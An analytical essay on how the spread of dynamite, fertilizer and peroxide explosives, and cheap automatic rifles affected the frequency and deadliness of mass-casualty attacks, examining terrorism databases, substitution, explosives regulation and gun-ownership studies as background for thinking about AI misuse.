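# How the spread of dangerous technologies changed mass-casualty attacks, and what that suggests about AI misuse

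## What does it mean for a dangerous technology to spread, and how is its misuse counted?

A technology is democratized when using it comes to require less money, skill or permission, so that many more people can use it. This has happened to several dangerous technologies. Dynamite went on open sale in the late nineteenth century. Cheap automatic rifles reached guerrillas and criminals in the second half of the twentieth, and anyone can now download strong encryption or read a good deal of the science behind chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Artificial intelligence is also spreading quickly, so researchers have returned to the older cases for clues about whether individuals and groups will use it to kill large numbers of people.

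Researchers disagree about whether putting a destructive capability within reach of many people leads to more attacks, or larger ones. Cronin (2020), in *Technology and Strategic Surprise*, argues that it has done so before. In her account, Alfred Nobel's dynamite "set off the first global wave of modern terrorism", an anarchist campaign that killed or injured thousands of civilians. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman gave less weight to access. In *Policing Terrorism*, a 2008 guide for police chiefs from the US Justice Department's COPS Office, they pointed to portable anti-aircraft missiles. Manufacturers had made an estimated 700,000 since the 1970s, and older models cost as little as a few hundred dollars on the black market, but Clarke and Newman knew of none fired at a US airliner.

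A technology can raise the frequency of attacks (how many occur) without raising their severity (how many people each one kills), or the reverse. Researchers use different thresholds for what counts as a serious attack. Here, a mass-casualty attack means one that kills at least 10 people, and catastrophic misuse means deliberately using a technology to kill thousands or more.

### Four things that can spread

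Published knowledge spreads fastest. The brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013 used instructions from al-Qaeda's online magazine, according to *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020), a review of Cronin's book *Power to the People*.

Practical skill spreads more slowly, because much of it is tacit knowledge, which comes from doing a task and is hard to write down. The COPS Office guide describes attackers who had a grenade launcher but could not aim it well enough, and who hit a Yugoslav plane instead of the El Al airliner they were firing at.

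Materials can spread or stay scarce regardless of what people know. Cronin notes that in the nineteenth century the public could buy chemicals, wiring kits and explosives at a hardware store or by mail. Enriched uranium, by contrast, has never been sold in shops. A scarce input like this is a chokepoint if an attack cannot happen without it.

Someone who buys a finished product doesn't need the knowledge, skill or materials to make it. The buyer of a Kalashnikov rifle needs some practice, but no metallurgy or factory. Selling a working device therefore usually changes more than publishing its design. It also helps to ask what people mean when they call a weapon "available", because often they mean only that the knowledge to make it is available.

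### Open and closed technologies

Cronin sorts periods of invention by who can take part. In a closed technological revolution, social, political or economic forces restrict access to new technology. In an open one, the public can buy, use and pass on the technology, and find purposes for it that the inventor never intended. *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of scholarly reviews of *Power to the People* with Cronin's reply, treats this distinction as the core of her argument.

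Cronin distinguishes closed technologies from open ones. Her closed examples are nuclear weapons, battleships, jet fighters and radar, which were expensive, rare and difficult to build, and came out of long government programmes protected by secrecy rules and security clearances. Her open examples are dynamite, the radio and the aeroplane. Civilians developed each of these for less than $1,000. She says that closed technologies "proliferate", which governments can track, while open ones "diffuse", as telegraphs and cars did, through so many ordinary sales that no one keeps a list. She classes smartphones, small drones, gene-editing tools and simple forms of AI as open.

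Whether a technology is open can change over time. The Soviet Union at first guarded the Kalashnikov as a military secret, then exported it and let allies manufacture it, and copies followed. Knowing that a technology is open is also not enough to predict whether attackers will use it, since most of what the public can buy has never hurt anyone.

### What attackers look for

Cronin offers a list of traits for that. The criminologists Clarke and Newman had already drawn up their own, with the acronym MURDEROUS. The two lists overlap heavily, although Cronin worked from the history of dynamite and the Kalashnikov, and Clarke and Newman from the study of ordinary crime.

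| Cronin's traits, as Hammes lists them | Nearest item in MURDEROUS |
|---|---|
| Accessible, cheap | Obtainable |
| Simple to use | Uncomplicated |
| Transportable | Removable (light enough to carry, and so to steal) |
| Concealable | Undetectable |
| Effective | Destructive, Reliable |
| Useful in a wide range of contexts | Multipurpose |
| Part of a cluster of technologies that magnify its effects | None |
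| Symbolically resonant | None |
| Open to unexpected uses | None |
| None | Enjoyable, Safe (for the attacker) |

Clarke and Newman thought availability was perhaps the most important item on the list, and they used the list to explain why terrorists so rarely turn to weapons of mass destruction. Such weapons are hard to get, complicated to make and use, unpredictable, and liable to harm the attackers and their sympathizers. They expected terrorists to keep using mainly guns and explosives.

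Nobody has tested either list empirically. Clarke and Newman admit in the COPS Office guide that they arrived at theirs by "trying to think like terrorists" and that research could refine it. Cronin, replying to her reviewers in the roundtable, says that she chose two standout technologies and never meant to sample lethal technologies at random. She also asked why some rival explosives failed to catch on, which helps, but she knew every outcome before she looked for its cause. With nine or ten loosely defined traits, an analyst can nearly always find one that explains a success or failure afterwards. The anti-aircraft missiles are portable, destructive and fairly cheap, but if attackers neglect them, the analyst can say that they are too complicated.

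Deborah Avant, one of the reviewers gathered by Law and colleagues, objects that nearly all the traits that make a technology useful to killers also make it useful to everyone else. A mobile phone, for example, scores well on most of them. Lists of these traits may therefore help predict which weapon a determined attacker will pick, but not how many such attackers there are.

### From access to deaths

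The gap between access and harm is easier to see as a multiplication:

**expected deaths per year = people with access × share who want to attack × share of those who try in a given year × share of attempts that succeed × deaths per success**

The first four terms together give the number of successful attacks a year, which is frequency. The last is severity.

As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people can get hold of a weapon and one in 1,000 of them, or ten people, wants to attack. If one in ten of those tries in a given year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success kills 20 people, the attacks cause two deaths a year on average.

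Now the technology spreads and another 10 million people gain access, roughly a thousandfold rise. If they resemble the first group in every respect, they add 2,000 deaths a year. But they may well differ. When access was difficult, some people sought it because they meant to attack. The newcomers mostly acquire the technology for ordinary reasons, and perhaps only one in a million of them wants to kill with it. They may also have the instructions but lack the practical skill or the controlled material, so that only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds.

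| The 10 million newcomers | Would-be attackers | Attempts a year | Successes a year | Added deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just like the first group | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 2,000 |
| As willing, but short of another input | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| As able, but rarely willing | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Rarely willing and short of another input | 10 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

If the newcomers are rarely willing to misuse the technology and also lack a necessary input, a thousandfold rise in access raises deaths from 2 to 2.02 a year. But if they are willing and lack only that input, a tool that supplied it would raise the deaths they cause from 20 to 2,000 a year, even if no more people gained access.

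In practice, changing one term can change the others. Hammes describes a feedback loop among the anarchists, whose successful bombings drew others to anarchism, so access to dynamite increased the number of people who wanted to use it. Newcomers can also be more dangerous than the people who already had access. Where access used to require years of training and an employer's trust, those hurdles probably kept out some of the angriest and least stable people, and lowering them would let in a group with more such people. Deaths per successful attack is also an average, which a handful of very large attacks can dominate.

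### Who keeps the count

Estimates of any of these terms depend on records of past attacks. The main public record is the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), maintained by START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland. According to START's *About GTD*, the database covers more than 200,000 domestic and international attacks from 1970 through 2020, including over 88,000 bombings. It includes only attacks by non-state actors, meaning people or groups that do not act for a government. An attack must also meet at least two of three criteria: it has a political, economic, religious or social goal; it is intended to coerce, intimidate or send a message to an audience beyond the immediate victims; and it takes place outside legitimate warfare.

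RAND, a US research institute, built the older RAND-MIPT database with the Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism in Oklahoma City. Its records begin in 1968 but leave out domestic attacks until 1998, which is a large omission because most terrorism is domestic.

START has a separate database, POICN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Binder and Ackerman (2019) introduced it in *Pick Your POICN* with 517 events from 1990 to 2017, about 18 a year. It covers events related to CBRN terrorism, a wider category than completed attacks. Binder and Ackerman write that most earlier scholarship had relied on theory or on a few prominent cases. START also keeps a database of attacks on nuclear facilities.

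None of these provides a continuous record up to the present. The GTD stops in 2020 because START lost the funding to collect more data, according to START's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) draws on a commercial database, TerrorismTracker, whose records start only in January 2007. Comparing the years of generative AI with the 1970s would therefore require joining the two databases, which is risky because START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) warns that the GTD is not directly comparable with other sources.

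### What the counts miss

Cronin says in the roundtable that robust data on terrorism begin in about 1970. By then dynamite was a century old and the Kalashnikov had been in service for two decades, so evidence about attacks before these weapons spread has to come largely from newspapers and archives. Cronin describes how new telegraph cables carried reports of "dynamitings" around the world and how such stories helped to build the mass-market press. Some of the rise in reported bombings may therefore reflect increased news coverage.

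After 1970, the problem is how people gathered the data. Until 1997 the Pinkerton Global Intelligence Service, a private security firm, logged incidents on index cards as they happened, and it later lost the cards for 1993 in an office move. Other researchers compiled the data for 1998 to 2007 mostly in retrospect, when some of the news sources had disappeared. START took over in 2012 with far more sources and software to search them, and it cautions that comparing 2011 with 2012 probably overstates the increase in attacks and deaths. The political scientist Robert Pape and colleagues have argued that these shifts make the GTD untrustworthy. Its researchers replied in Good Authority that the standards for inclusion had stayed the same and that the supply of news articles had changed. That is a fair defence of the coders, but the trend is still unreliable, because a growing supply of articles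 can raise the count even when the standards stay the same.

Terrorism databases can give very different totals for the same year. For 2022, HSToday's *The Crucial Role of Open Source Data in Combating Terrorism* reports 3,955 incidents and 6,701 deaths in the Global Terrorism Index, but 7,341 incidents and 21,943 deaths in GRID, another database of terrorist incidents. Deaths per incident also differ, at 1.7 and 3.0. The main reasons are that the databases define terrorism and collect reports differently, and violence in war zones is a large part of the difficulty. The GTD also includes some insurgent attacks, though START warns against treating it as a full record of them.

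The line between terrorism and ordinary crime can also be unclear. In 1982 someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules in the Chicago area and killed seven people. The police never found the killer or learned the motive. Clarke and Newman, in the COPS Office guide, say that people would now call this terrorism. It is doubtful that the case meets START's criteria, because without a known motive it clearly satisfies only the third, that the act took place outside warfare. A study of terrorism can reasonably leave such a case out, but a study of what happens when poisons or guns are easy to get has to include it, and so needs homicide and mass-shooting records as well as terrorism data.

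The GTD includes failed attacks but leaves out plots that never reached an attempt. People who gave up on a weapon because they could not make it work mostly leave no record anywhere. These gaps hide the terms in the multiplication that matter most. If a weapon's base rate (its number of attacks per year, or per person with access) is close to zero, that might be because few people wanted it, because few of those tried, or because many tried and failed. A tool that improves the odds of success would make much difference only in the last case.

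### Compared with what?

A technology's effect is the difference between the attacks that happened and those that would have happened without it, which even a perfect count of attacks would not show. If a group kills 20 people with a bomb and would otherwise have shot and killed 15, the bomb added five deaths, though a database would list all 20. For a single attacker, the effect is called uplift, meaning how much a tool raises their chance of success over what was already available, so instructions that repeat a library book provide no uplift.

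Substitution, an attacker's switch from one weapon to another when access or cost changes, is therefore central, and the evidence on it is mixed. Clarke and Newman think that people exaggerate it, and they cite airline hijacking. Around the start of 1973, US airports began to screen passengers and baggage, and the United States and Cuba agreed to return hijackers. US hijackings fell from an average of 27 a year in 1971 and 1972 to 9.4 a year from 1973 to 1985. Over the same periods, hijackings elsewhere fell from 33 to 22.7 a year and bombings of aircraft from 4.5 to 2.3, so hijackers do not seem to have moved abroad or taken up bombs. But hijackings elsewhere had already fallen to 33 from 58 a year in 1969 and 1970, before the new measures. The figures also cover only aircraft, so they would not include a group that switched to kidnapping diplomats. The COPS Office guide itself gives an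 example of substitution: after a truck bomb failed to destroy the World Trade Center, the attackers used a different weapon against the same target.

Other things also change while a technology spreads. According to figures Cronin cites, rebels won 34.9 percent of their wars against states between 1900 and 1949 and 55 percent after 1950, as the Kalashnikov spread around the world. She cautions that the rifle is not the only reason. Colonial empires were collapsing in the same decades, and the superpowers were arming rebels. A more persuasive test compares places that got a technology with similar places that did not. Hammes relays Cronin's finding that most of 1,291 reported dynamite bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. That is a step towards such a test, although the factories may also have been near the mines, railways and cities where bombers already had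 disputes.

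## Did dynamite and later explosives make attacks more frequent or deadlier?

Before 1867, bombers had two main explosives. Gunpowder was cheap and familiar but weak for its weight, so bombers needed barrels of it to do serious damage. Nitroglycerine was far more powerful, but a knock could set it off, and accidents killed many of the workers who handled it. In 1867 the Swedish chemist Alfred Nobel patented dynamite, a stabilized form of nitroglycerine that people could store, ship and carry by hand. According to Overland, an Australian magazine, this made the explosive much safer to use in mines, on building sites and in the tunnels of the growing railways.

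Industrial demand then spread dynamite. Nobel patented it and built factories around the world, but competitors copied him, and Cronin counts as many as 125 varieties. Governments were slow to restrict a product that railways and mines relied on, even after a wave of accidents and attacks. Armies took little interest because they wanted explosives for long-range artillery and found dynamite too shattering and unstable for that. Boyd Brown, one of the reviewers gathered by Law and colleagues, notes that terrorists therefore got ahead of the military in using it in small bombs.

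Small bombs existed before dynamite. In January 1858 the Italian nationalist Felice Orsini and his accomplices threw three at Napoleon III's carriage outside the Paris opera. The bombs killed eight people and wounded 156, according to Crossland (2021), in *Radical Warfare's First "Superweapon"*. Dynamite made such weapons more powerful, and it was sold as an ordinary commercial product. Benda (2025), writing about bombings in the United States, quotes Cronin's description of it as the first "widely accessible, commoditized, inexpensive, and highly portable high explosive".

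### What Cronin's count can show

The main numerical evidence that attacks followed the supply of dynamite is Cronin's count of 1,291 reported bombings, most of them within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. Her book came out of ten years of data collection, and she has posted her team's databases on her website, where other researchers can check them. The count probably covers famous capital cities well but may miss minor blasts in remote places such as mining towns.

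Newspapers of the period also exaggerated. Crossland describes how they called all sorts of devices "Orsini bombs" and reported enormous stores of them. In 1872 a Paris police official told a government inquiry that he had seized 24,000 of them, yet Crossland finds that attackers rarely used them in the 1870s. Counts of completed bombings are more reliable than counts of plots, because an explosion is harder to invent than a hidden store of bombs. Even so, newspapers disagreed about whether anyone had died when a man threw a bomb into a crowd in Florence in 1878.

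Being within 150 miles of a factory is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A circle with that radius covers about 70,000 square miles, more than England and Wales together, so a few well-placed factories would have put much of industrial Europe within range. If 80 percent of city-dwellers lived that close to a factory, about 80 percent of bombings would have happened there even if the factories made no difference. It would be more useful to know how far the share of bombings near factories exceeded the share of people there, or better still, the share of mines, strikes and large cities.

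Comparing the dates of attacks and factory openings would also help. If dynamite drove the attacks, bombings in a district should have risen after a factory opened there, while political stabbings and shootings should not have. If those rose too, the more likely cause is a local conflict, with dynamite as one of several available weapons.

Bombers who were organized enough to travel could attack distant targets. In February 1884 one bomb exploded at Victoria station in London and another failed to go off at Charing Cross. Vivian Majendie, the government's inspector of explosives, examined the remains and concluded that the explosives and clock parts were American, according to The Conversation.

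Cronin counts 216 political bombings in the United States between 1867 and 1934, or about three a year. Hammes cites a New York Times report that by 1908 a single American city was having about one bombing a month. That is nearly four times the national average for political bombings, so either 1908 was an unusual year or most bombs were used in private quarrels and ordinary crime.

Dynamite very probably made bombings more common, but it is hard to say by how much because nobody has a comparable count for the decades before it. Americans were already using bombs against each other in the 1870s. Kenna (2011), in *The Fenian Dynamite Campaign and the Irish American Impetus for Dynamite Terror*, describes a gunpowder parcel bomb sent to New York City's financial comptroller in 1873 and another that a Philadelphia man built for his mother-in-law in 1874. But long bombing campaigns in cities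 seem to have begun only in the 1880s.

### The Fenians and the anarchists

The Fenians, who wanted to end British rule in Ireland by force, ran the first such campaign. After their 1867 rising collapsed, some Fenians living in the United States grew tired of waiting for another chance, and from 1881 to 1885 they sent bombers to London, Glasgow, Liverpool and elsewhere. Whelehan (2012), in *The Dynamiters*, calls this the first urban bombing campaign in history.

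Kenna argues that faith in science was the most important influence on the Fenians. John Finerty, a Fenian congressman from Illinois, declared that "one skilled scientist is worth an army". Organizers handed out weapons manuals at meetings and opened a dynamite school in Brooklyn, which charged $30 for a month's course. They advertised its teacher, Professor Mezzeroff, as a Russian expert, but he was an Irishman called Smith or Rodgers.

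The whole campaign killed about four people, including bombers who died when their own device went off early under London Bridge. Many of the bombs failed, as Whelehan notes, and the bombers mostly chose symbolic public buildings. On a Saturday in January 1885, they set off three bombs almost at once, in the House of Commons, Westminster Hall and the Tower of London. The Commons chamber was empty, and few people were hurt.

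An earlier attack with gunpowder killed about three times as many people as four years of dynamite bombings. In December 1867, Fenians trying to free a prisoner from Clerkenwell jail in London used far too much powder to blow a hole in the wall. The explosion brought down about sixty yards of wall, killed 12 people and injured more than 100. The charge weighed hundreds of pounds and stood in a street of houses, whereas the later bombers carried theirs in hand luggage and targeted buildings.

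However, death tolls are a poor guide to what the bombers wanted. The historian M.L.R. Smith wrote that the campaign had "little effect" and that its purpose was hard to make out. Weinger (2022), in *The Fenian Dynamite Campaign in the British Press*, objects that one of its leaders, Jeremiah O'Donovan Rossa, had set out its aim in print in 1884. The Fenians also had reason to think that explosions worked, because Prime Minister William Gladstone said publicly after the Clerkenwell blast that it had convinced him to deal with Irish grievances.

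Anarchist attacks came next and spread much further. The historian Jensen (2009), in *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s*, counts attacks in sixteen countries between 1880 and 1914. He calculates that anarchists killed at least 160 people and injured about 500 outside Russia, or fewer than five deaths a year. That total includes deaths from guns and daggers, so bombs killed fewer. Jensen thinks daggers and pistols were often more practical and lethal than dynamite. The assassins of the president of France in 1894, the empress of Austria in 1898, the king of Italy in 1900 and the US president in 1901 all used a blade or a revolver.

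The public nevertheless feared dynamite above all. In the introduction to *The Battle against Anarchist Terrorism*, Jensen (2014) compares this fear to the later fear of the atomic bomb, and thinks much of it came from the lone attacker whom nobody could identify in advance. Dynamite was widely available, but it killed too few people to be "the first widely available weapon of mass destruction", as the History News Network still describes it.

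A few attacks account for much of the death toll from anarchist violence. In 1893 an anarchist killed at least 30 people in Barcelona with Orsini-type bombs, by Crossland's figure. That is nearly a fifth of the deaths Jensen counts over 35 years. Deaths were even more concentrated after 1914. Leaving out Russia and the worst years in Spain, Jensen finds at least 93 deaths from anarchist attacks, 54 of them in two bombings, on Wall Street in 1920 and in a Milan theatre in 1921. Statisticians call this pattern, in which rare but very large events cause a large share of the harm, a heavy tail. It makes averages unreliable, because one more attack like Barcelona's would have changed them noticeably.

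The Wall Street bomber left a horse-drawn wagon full of dynamite and scrap metal opposite the J.P. Morgan bank, and it exploded shortly after noon, when clerks and secretaries filled the street. The death toll is 30 according to Hammes, 33 according to Jensen, and 38 according to Readex, a publisher of historical newspapers. The wagon made the attack deadlier because it could carry far more than a person could and attracted no attention in a city full of deliveries. Police never charged anyone, though several historians suspect Mario Buda, an Italian anarchist. It was the deadliest terrorist attack in American history up to that point, and it came 53 years after Nobel's patent. Anyone judging dynamite by its first three or four decades in the United States would have underestimated what a single bomber could do with it.

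### Russia had the same dynamite

Russian revolutionaries used dynamite early, and they killed Tsar Alexander II with a bomb in 1881. Yet Jensen writes that anarchist terrorism did not exist in Russia until the revolution of 1905, when insurrection broke out and the central government temporarily lost control. Political killers then murdered 4,000 people in 1906 and 1907 alone. The historian Anna Geifman, whose estimates Jensen cites, attributes at least half of those deaths to anarchists. She estimates that terrorists of all kinds killed or wounded 17,000 people between 1901 and 1916, and believes that anarchists were responsible for most of these casualties.

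The 17,000 Russian casualties include both dead and wounded, so the comparable figure for the rest of the world is the roughly 660 people anarchists killed or injured, not the 160 they killed. If anarchists caused just over half of the Russian casualties, they killed or wounded about 8,500 people, 13 times as many as anarchists elsewhere, in less than half the time. The gap is larger for deaths alone. Russian anarchists killed about 2,000 people in two years, by Geifman's estimate, while anarchists elsewhere killed 160 in 35 years.

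Access to explosives can't explain a gap of that size. Western Europe and the United States had more mines, railways and factories than Russia did, and presumably at least as much dynamite. The terms that differed in the earlier multiplication were the share of people who wanted to attack and the share who tried. Collapsing state authority raised both, and probably also raised the success rate, because the police could no longer stop attackers. Weak government also made every other weapon more useful. Neither Geifman's estimates nor Jensen's separate bombs from guns, so explosives may have caused only a minority of the Russian deaths.

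Barcelona after the First World War fits the same explanation. Gunmen working for employers and for anarchist unions murdered more than 700 people between January 1919 and December 1923, according to one source Jensen uses, and at the worst point they were killing sixteen a week. Both sides also threw bombs, but they mainly used pistols. Randall Law points out in the roundtable on Cronin's book that the largest terrorist campaign of the nineteenth century in the United States was waged by the Ku Klux Klan, other white supremacists and complicit officials after the Civil War. They relied heavily on lynching, which requires no new technology.

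The Russian case shows that political conditions can change the number of deaths a hundredfold while the technology stays the same. The record of dynamite contains no example of the technology alone causing a change that large. Dynamite may still have mattered, because a better weapon can add many deaths where many people want to kill.

### Trucks, fertilizer and peroxide

On 19 April 1995, Timothy McVeigh, who hated the federal government, parked a rented truck outside a federal office building in Oklahoma City. A fertilizer-based bomb in the truck killed 168 people. Its main charge weighed about 5,000 pounds, according to the National Academies' *History of High-Profile Bombing Attacks* (2018), which lists 41 attacks and plots from 1970 to 2017 with the estimated size of each charge.

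Like dynamite, fertilizer was sold openly because an industry needed it. Farmers buy it by the ton, so for the first time a very small group could assemble thousands of pounds of explosive without stealing any or getting it from a government. Cheap trucks let them deliver it. Of the 12 pre-2000 attacks and plots that the National Academies list, 11 involved charges of about 1,000 pounds or more.

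But the size of the charge is a poor predictor of deaths. The table lists some of the National Academies' estimates alongside the number of victims.

| Bombing | Main charge, pounds | People killed, excluding bombers |
|---|---|---|
| US barracks, Beirut, 1983 | 20,000 | 241 |
| Khobar Towers, Saudi Arabia, 1996 | 20,000 | 19 |
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | 5,000 | 168 |
| Bishopsgate, London, 1993 | 2,000–4,000 | 1 |
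| Manchester city centre, 1996 | 1,000–3,000 | 0 |
| Bali nightclubs, 2002 | 2,000 | 202 |
| Madrid trains, 2004 | 10–20 | about 190 |
| London underground and bus, 2005 | 10–20 | 52 |

The attackers' intent and where they put their bombs mattered more than the type or amount of explosive. The Madrid figure is evidently for each of ten bombs, and the London figure for each of four. Even in total, the Madrid bombers used a small fraction of the explosive McVeigh used, yet they killed more people. Their main charge was dynamite, a technology then 137 years old, and they put it on crowded commuter trains. In Manchester, the Irish Republican Army (IRA) telephoned a warning before its truck bomb exploded, and the police cleared the streets in time. The same bomb could have killed hundreds if the IRA had given no warning.

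US courts and officials have held Iran responsible for supporting the groups behind the two largest bombs in the table. Those bombs are therefore weak evidence of what a group can do with openly available materials.

After 2000, homemade peroxide explosives became common in attacks in Western cities. People can make them from consumer products, but they are unstable and dangerous to the maker, which discourages large batches. Bombers used them in London in 2005, Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and at a concert in Manchester in 2017. Where the National Academies give a charge size for these attacks, it is no more than about 40 pounds. The explosives also sometimes fail to detonate. Two weeks after the London bombings, four men tried to repeat the attack with the same kind of explosive, and none of their main charges went off.

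Large bombs nearly disappear from the National Academies' list after 2004. Only three of the 18 attacks and plots from 2005 onwards involved 1,000 pounds or more. Police stopped two of those, in Ontario and in Germany. The third was in Oslo in 2011, where the bomber went on to kill far more people with guns. The National Academies chose high-profile cases and included none of the many truck bombings in Iraq and Afghanistan, so the trend covers Western countries and attacks that Western governments noticed. In those cases, bombs got smaller while homemade explosives became easier to learn about.

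### Did explosives laws work?

According to Hammes, Cronin argues that European governments reduced bombings in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries by regulating dynamite. In her account, the United States did not regulate it, and bombings continued there until the country dealt with the social causes.

The order of events in Britain does not fit this view well. Parliament passed its first Explosives Act in 1875, with advice from Majendie, and it covered the manufacture and sale of gunpowder and dynamite. The Fenian campaign began six years later. The Act may well have made dynamite harder to get in Britain, which would explain why the bombers brought American materials and trained people to make explosives themselves. But in doing so they got around the law, with some loss of reliability.

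Other governments passed laws during the campaign or after it. Britain passed a further law against the criminal use of explosives in April 1883, Germany did so in 1884, Austria in 1885 and Belgium in 1886. France, Spain and Italy waited until the 1890s, when anarchists were already bombing them. The countries that legislated late had the worst of the violence, which appears to support Cronin, but Belgium had a law and still had bombings. Most of these laws also punished offenders rather than restricting access to dynamite. Jensen describes penalties for misusing explosives, and in the 1890s also for praising anarchist crimes or joining an anarchist group. A decline in bombing in a country with such a law is therefore little evidence of whether controlling supply works.

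Comparing Spain with Italy gives another reason to doubt that the laws did much. Both countries passed anti-anarchist laws in July 1894. After 1900 anarchist violence almost vanished from Italian politics, but in Spain it went on for decades. Jensen attributes the difference mainly to how the two governments treated workers. In Italy, Giovanni Giolitti, first as interior minister and then as prime minister, allowed unions and strikes, which gave people who might have thrown bombs other ways to fight their employers. He refused to pass new anti-anarchist laws and treated attackers as ordinary criminals or as mentally ill. When a man tried to kill the king in 1912, Giolitti mostly managed to keep the attacker's picture out of the newspapers. Spain's government broke strikes, tortured prisoners and executed a well-known anarchist teacher, Francisco Ferrer, whose death won the movement sympathy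 across Europe.

Police work is the other half of Jensen's account. From 1900 Italy posted officers and paid informers in New York, Buenos Aires, London, Paris and other cities with many Italian anarchists. In June 1906 police found several bombs in an anarchist's barber shop in Ancona, and two weeks later they found three more beside a railway line that the king was about to use. But one informer in Barcelona, the former anarchist Joan Rull, turned out to be planting the bombs that the authorities paid him to find. Jensen concludes that good intelligence helped but would not have been enough without social and political change, and that harsh repression made matters worse.

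His explanation fits more of the facts than Cronin's does, but he has not shown that explosives controls were useless. He compares a few countries that differed in many ways, and he already knew which of them had become calmer. He also concedes that no one can yet identify a specific attack that the international police agreements of 1898 and 1904 prevented. And because he groups explosives laws with bans on anarchist speech and membership, readers cannot separate the effects of the two.

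The American evidence is also inconclusive. Dynamite was easier to buy in the United States than in Europe, and on the afternoon of the Wall Street explosion police wondered whether a car had hit a truck carrying explosives to a nearby building site, which suggests such loads were common. But Jensen notes that the country had no national investigative bureau before 1910 and no central criminal records before the 1920s, so weak control of explosives coincided with weak policing. If Cronin is right that American bombings stopped once the country addressed their causes, they stopped without European-style regulation, which gives Jensen's view some support.

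Governments now control finished explosives much more strictly. Since 2003 almost everyone who buys them in the United States has needed a federal licence or permit. Regulators have therefore turned to precursors, the ordinary chemicals people can use to make explosives at home. A European Union regulation that took effect in 2014 barred the public from buying several of them above set concentrations without a licence and required sellers to report suspicious purchases. The EU tightened these rules in 2021. In 2007 the US Congress ordered a registration scheme for buyers of ammonium nitrate, a common fertilizer, but more than a decade later the Department of Homeland Security had not put one into force.

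Such rules do not explain well why the bombs in the National Academies' list got smaller. Bombers in Western Europe had turned to small peroxide charges by 2005, nine years before the EU regulation applied, and the IRA, which was responsible for several of the largest bombs, had stopped its campaign in 1997. Attackers in Paris, Brussels and Manchester still used peroxide explosives after the regulation took effect.

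There is better evidence that these controls help to catch people. In 2011 a chemical supplier told the FBI about a suspicious order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Lubbock, Texas, and agents arrested him before he had built a bomb. An attacker who needs a large amount of a controlled material has to deal with a seller, who can refuse, ask questions or call the police. Bombs that require less material give sellers fewer chances to do so. Controls on precursors are therefore likely to do more to prevent large bombs like the one in Oklahoma City than rucksack bombs like those on the Madrid trains, which killed at least as many people.

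## Did cheap, fast-firing guns change how many people attackers kill?

Cheap, fast-firing guns ought to let one attacker kill more people, because a factory-made rifle is ready to use, while a bomber usually has to put the weapon together and many bombs fail. Insurgents and terrorists got automatic rifles of the Kalashnikov type, which keep firing while the shooter holds the trigger, mainly from governments. Civilians got semi-automatic guns, which fire once for each pull of the trigger and reload themselves, mainly from shops.

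### The Kalashnikov

The Soviet army adopted the AK-47 in the late 1940s but guarded it closely. According to Boyd Brown in the roundtable by Law and colleagues, Stalin armed North Korea during the Korean War but sent none of the new rifles. In 1956 newspapers around the world printed a photograph of a Hungarian insurgent carrying one. Nikita Khrushchev then used the rifle to win allies and as a kind of currency for foreign trade, since the rouble had no value abroad. China, Egypt, Poland and East Germany began making it, and Yugoslavia reverse-engineered its own version.

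Governments gave these rifles to movements they favoured, and others leaked out of army stores. When the Albanian state collapsed in 1997, crowds looted several hundred thousand weapons from its depots. Common estimates put the number of Kalashnikov-type rifles in the world at 70 million to 100 million, though nobody has counted them. Cronin writes that they are five to ten times as widespread as the next most common family, the American M-16.

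Cronin argues that the rifle shifted the balance between insurgents and security forces. It was light, simple and very reliable, and in Hammes's summary of her account, it let small units at least match government troops in close fights. Insurgents usually chose when a fight began, so equal firepower gave them an advantage. This is a plausible explanation of how insurgents won skirmishes, but it doesn't show whether more people died, and in many of these wars the government's soldiers carried the same rifle.

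Cronin writes that Kalashnikovs kill a quarter of a million people every year, citing a 2006 newspaper article by Larry Kahaner, who also wrote a popular book about the rifle. The number probably doesn't come from a count, because in most wars nobody records which make of gun killed whom. Even a correct total would include people whom the same fighters would otherwise have killed with a different rifle.

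The role of fast-firing guns is clearer in some individual attacks. In Paris in November 2015, gunmen with Kalashnikov-type rifles killed nearly all of the 130 victims, while three suicide bombers outside the national stadium killed one bystander. French civilians cannot legally buy such rifles. Some of the attackers' rifles came from Yugoslav factories, decades after Yugoslavia copied the design.

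### Gun ownership across countries

Semi-automatic guns are a better test of what happens when ordinary people gain access, because laws on owning them differ so much between countries. *Public Mass Shooters and Firearms* (Lankford, 2016) compared 171 countries from 1966 to 2012. It counted public attackers who shot dead at least four people, leaving out purely domestic shootings, robberies, hostage-takings and most gang violence. Countries where civilians owned more guns tended to have more such attackers, while homicide and suicide rates made no clear difference. The United States accounted for 31 percent of the world's public mass shooters, according to the American Sociological Association's summary of the study, *U.S. has 5 percent of world's population*.

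The economist John Lott disputed this for years. In *Brought Into the Open*, Lott and Moody complain that Lankford took four years to release a dataset and that his definition did not match the FBI and New York police definitions he had claimed to follow. By Lott's count, the United States accounts for less than 1.43 percent of the shooters and 2.88 percent of the attacks, both below its share of the world's population. Those figures appear in *Mass Shootings by the Real Numbers*, an article in the National Rifle Association magazine America's 1st Freedom.

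Lankford replied in 2020 that he had studied only public mass shootings and that Lott and Moody had mixed a few of these in with other attacks, according to Armed With Reason's *Myth-Busting Monday*, a newsletter critical of Lott. The criminologist Jason Silva similarly points out in *Public Mass Shootings Around the World* that a count with high rates in Africa and western Asia included organized terrorism and battles over sovereignty. One raid by 30 militiamen would add 30 shooters to such a count.

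Lankford's definition suits a question about private individuals with guns better than Lott's does. But Lott has a point about missing cases, since a shooting in rural Uganda in 1970 was much less likely to appear in the archives than one in Texas. *Trends and Recommendations* (Peterson and Densley, 2026) gives a later estimate of 16 to 26 percent for the American share of the world's public mass shootings. That is lower than Lankford's figure but at least four times the country's share of world population.

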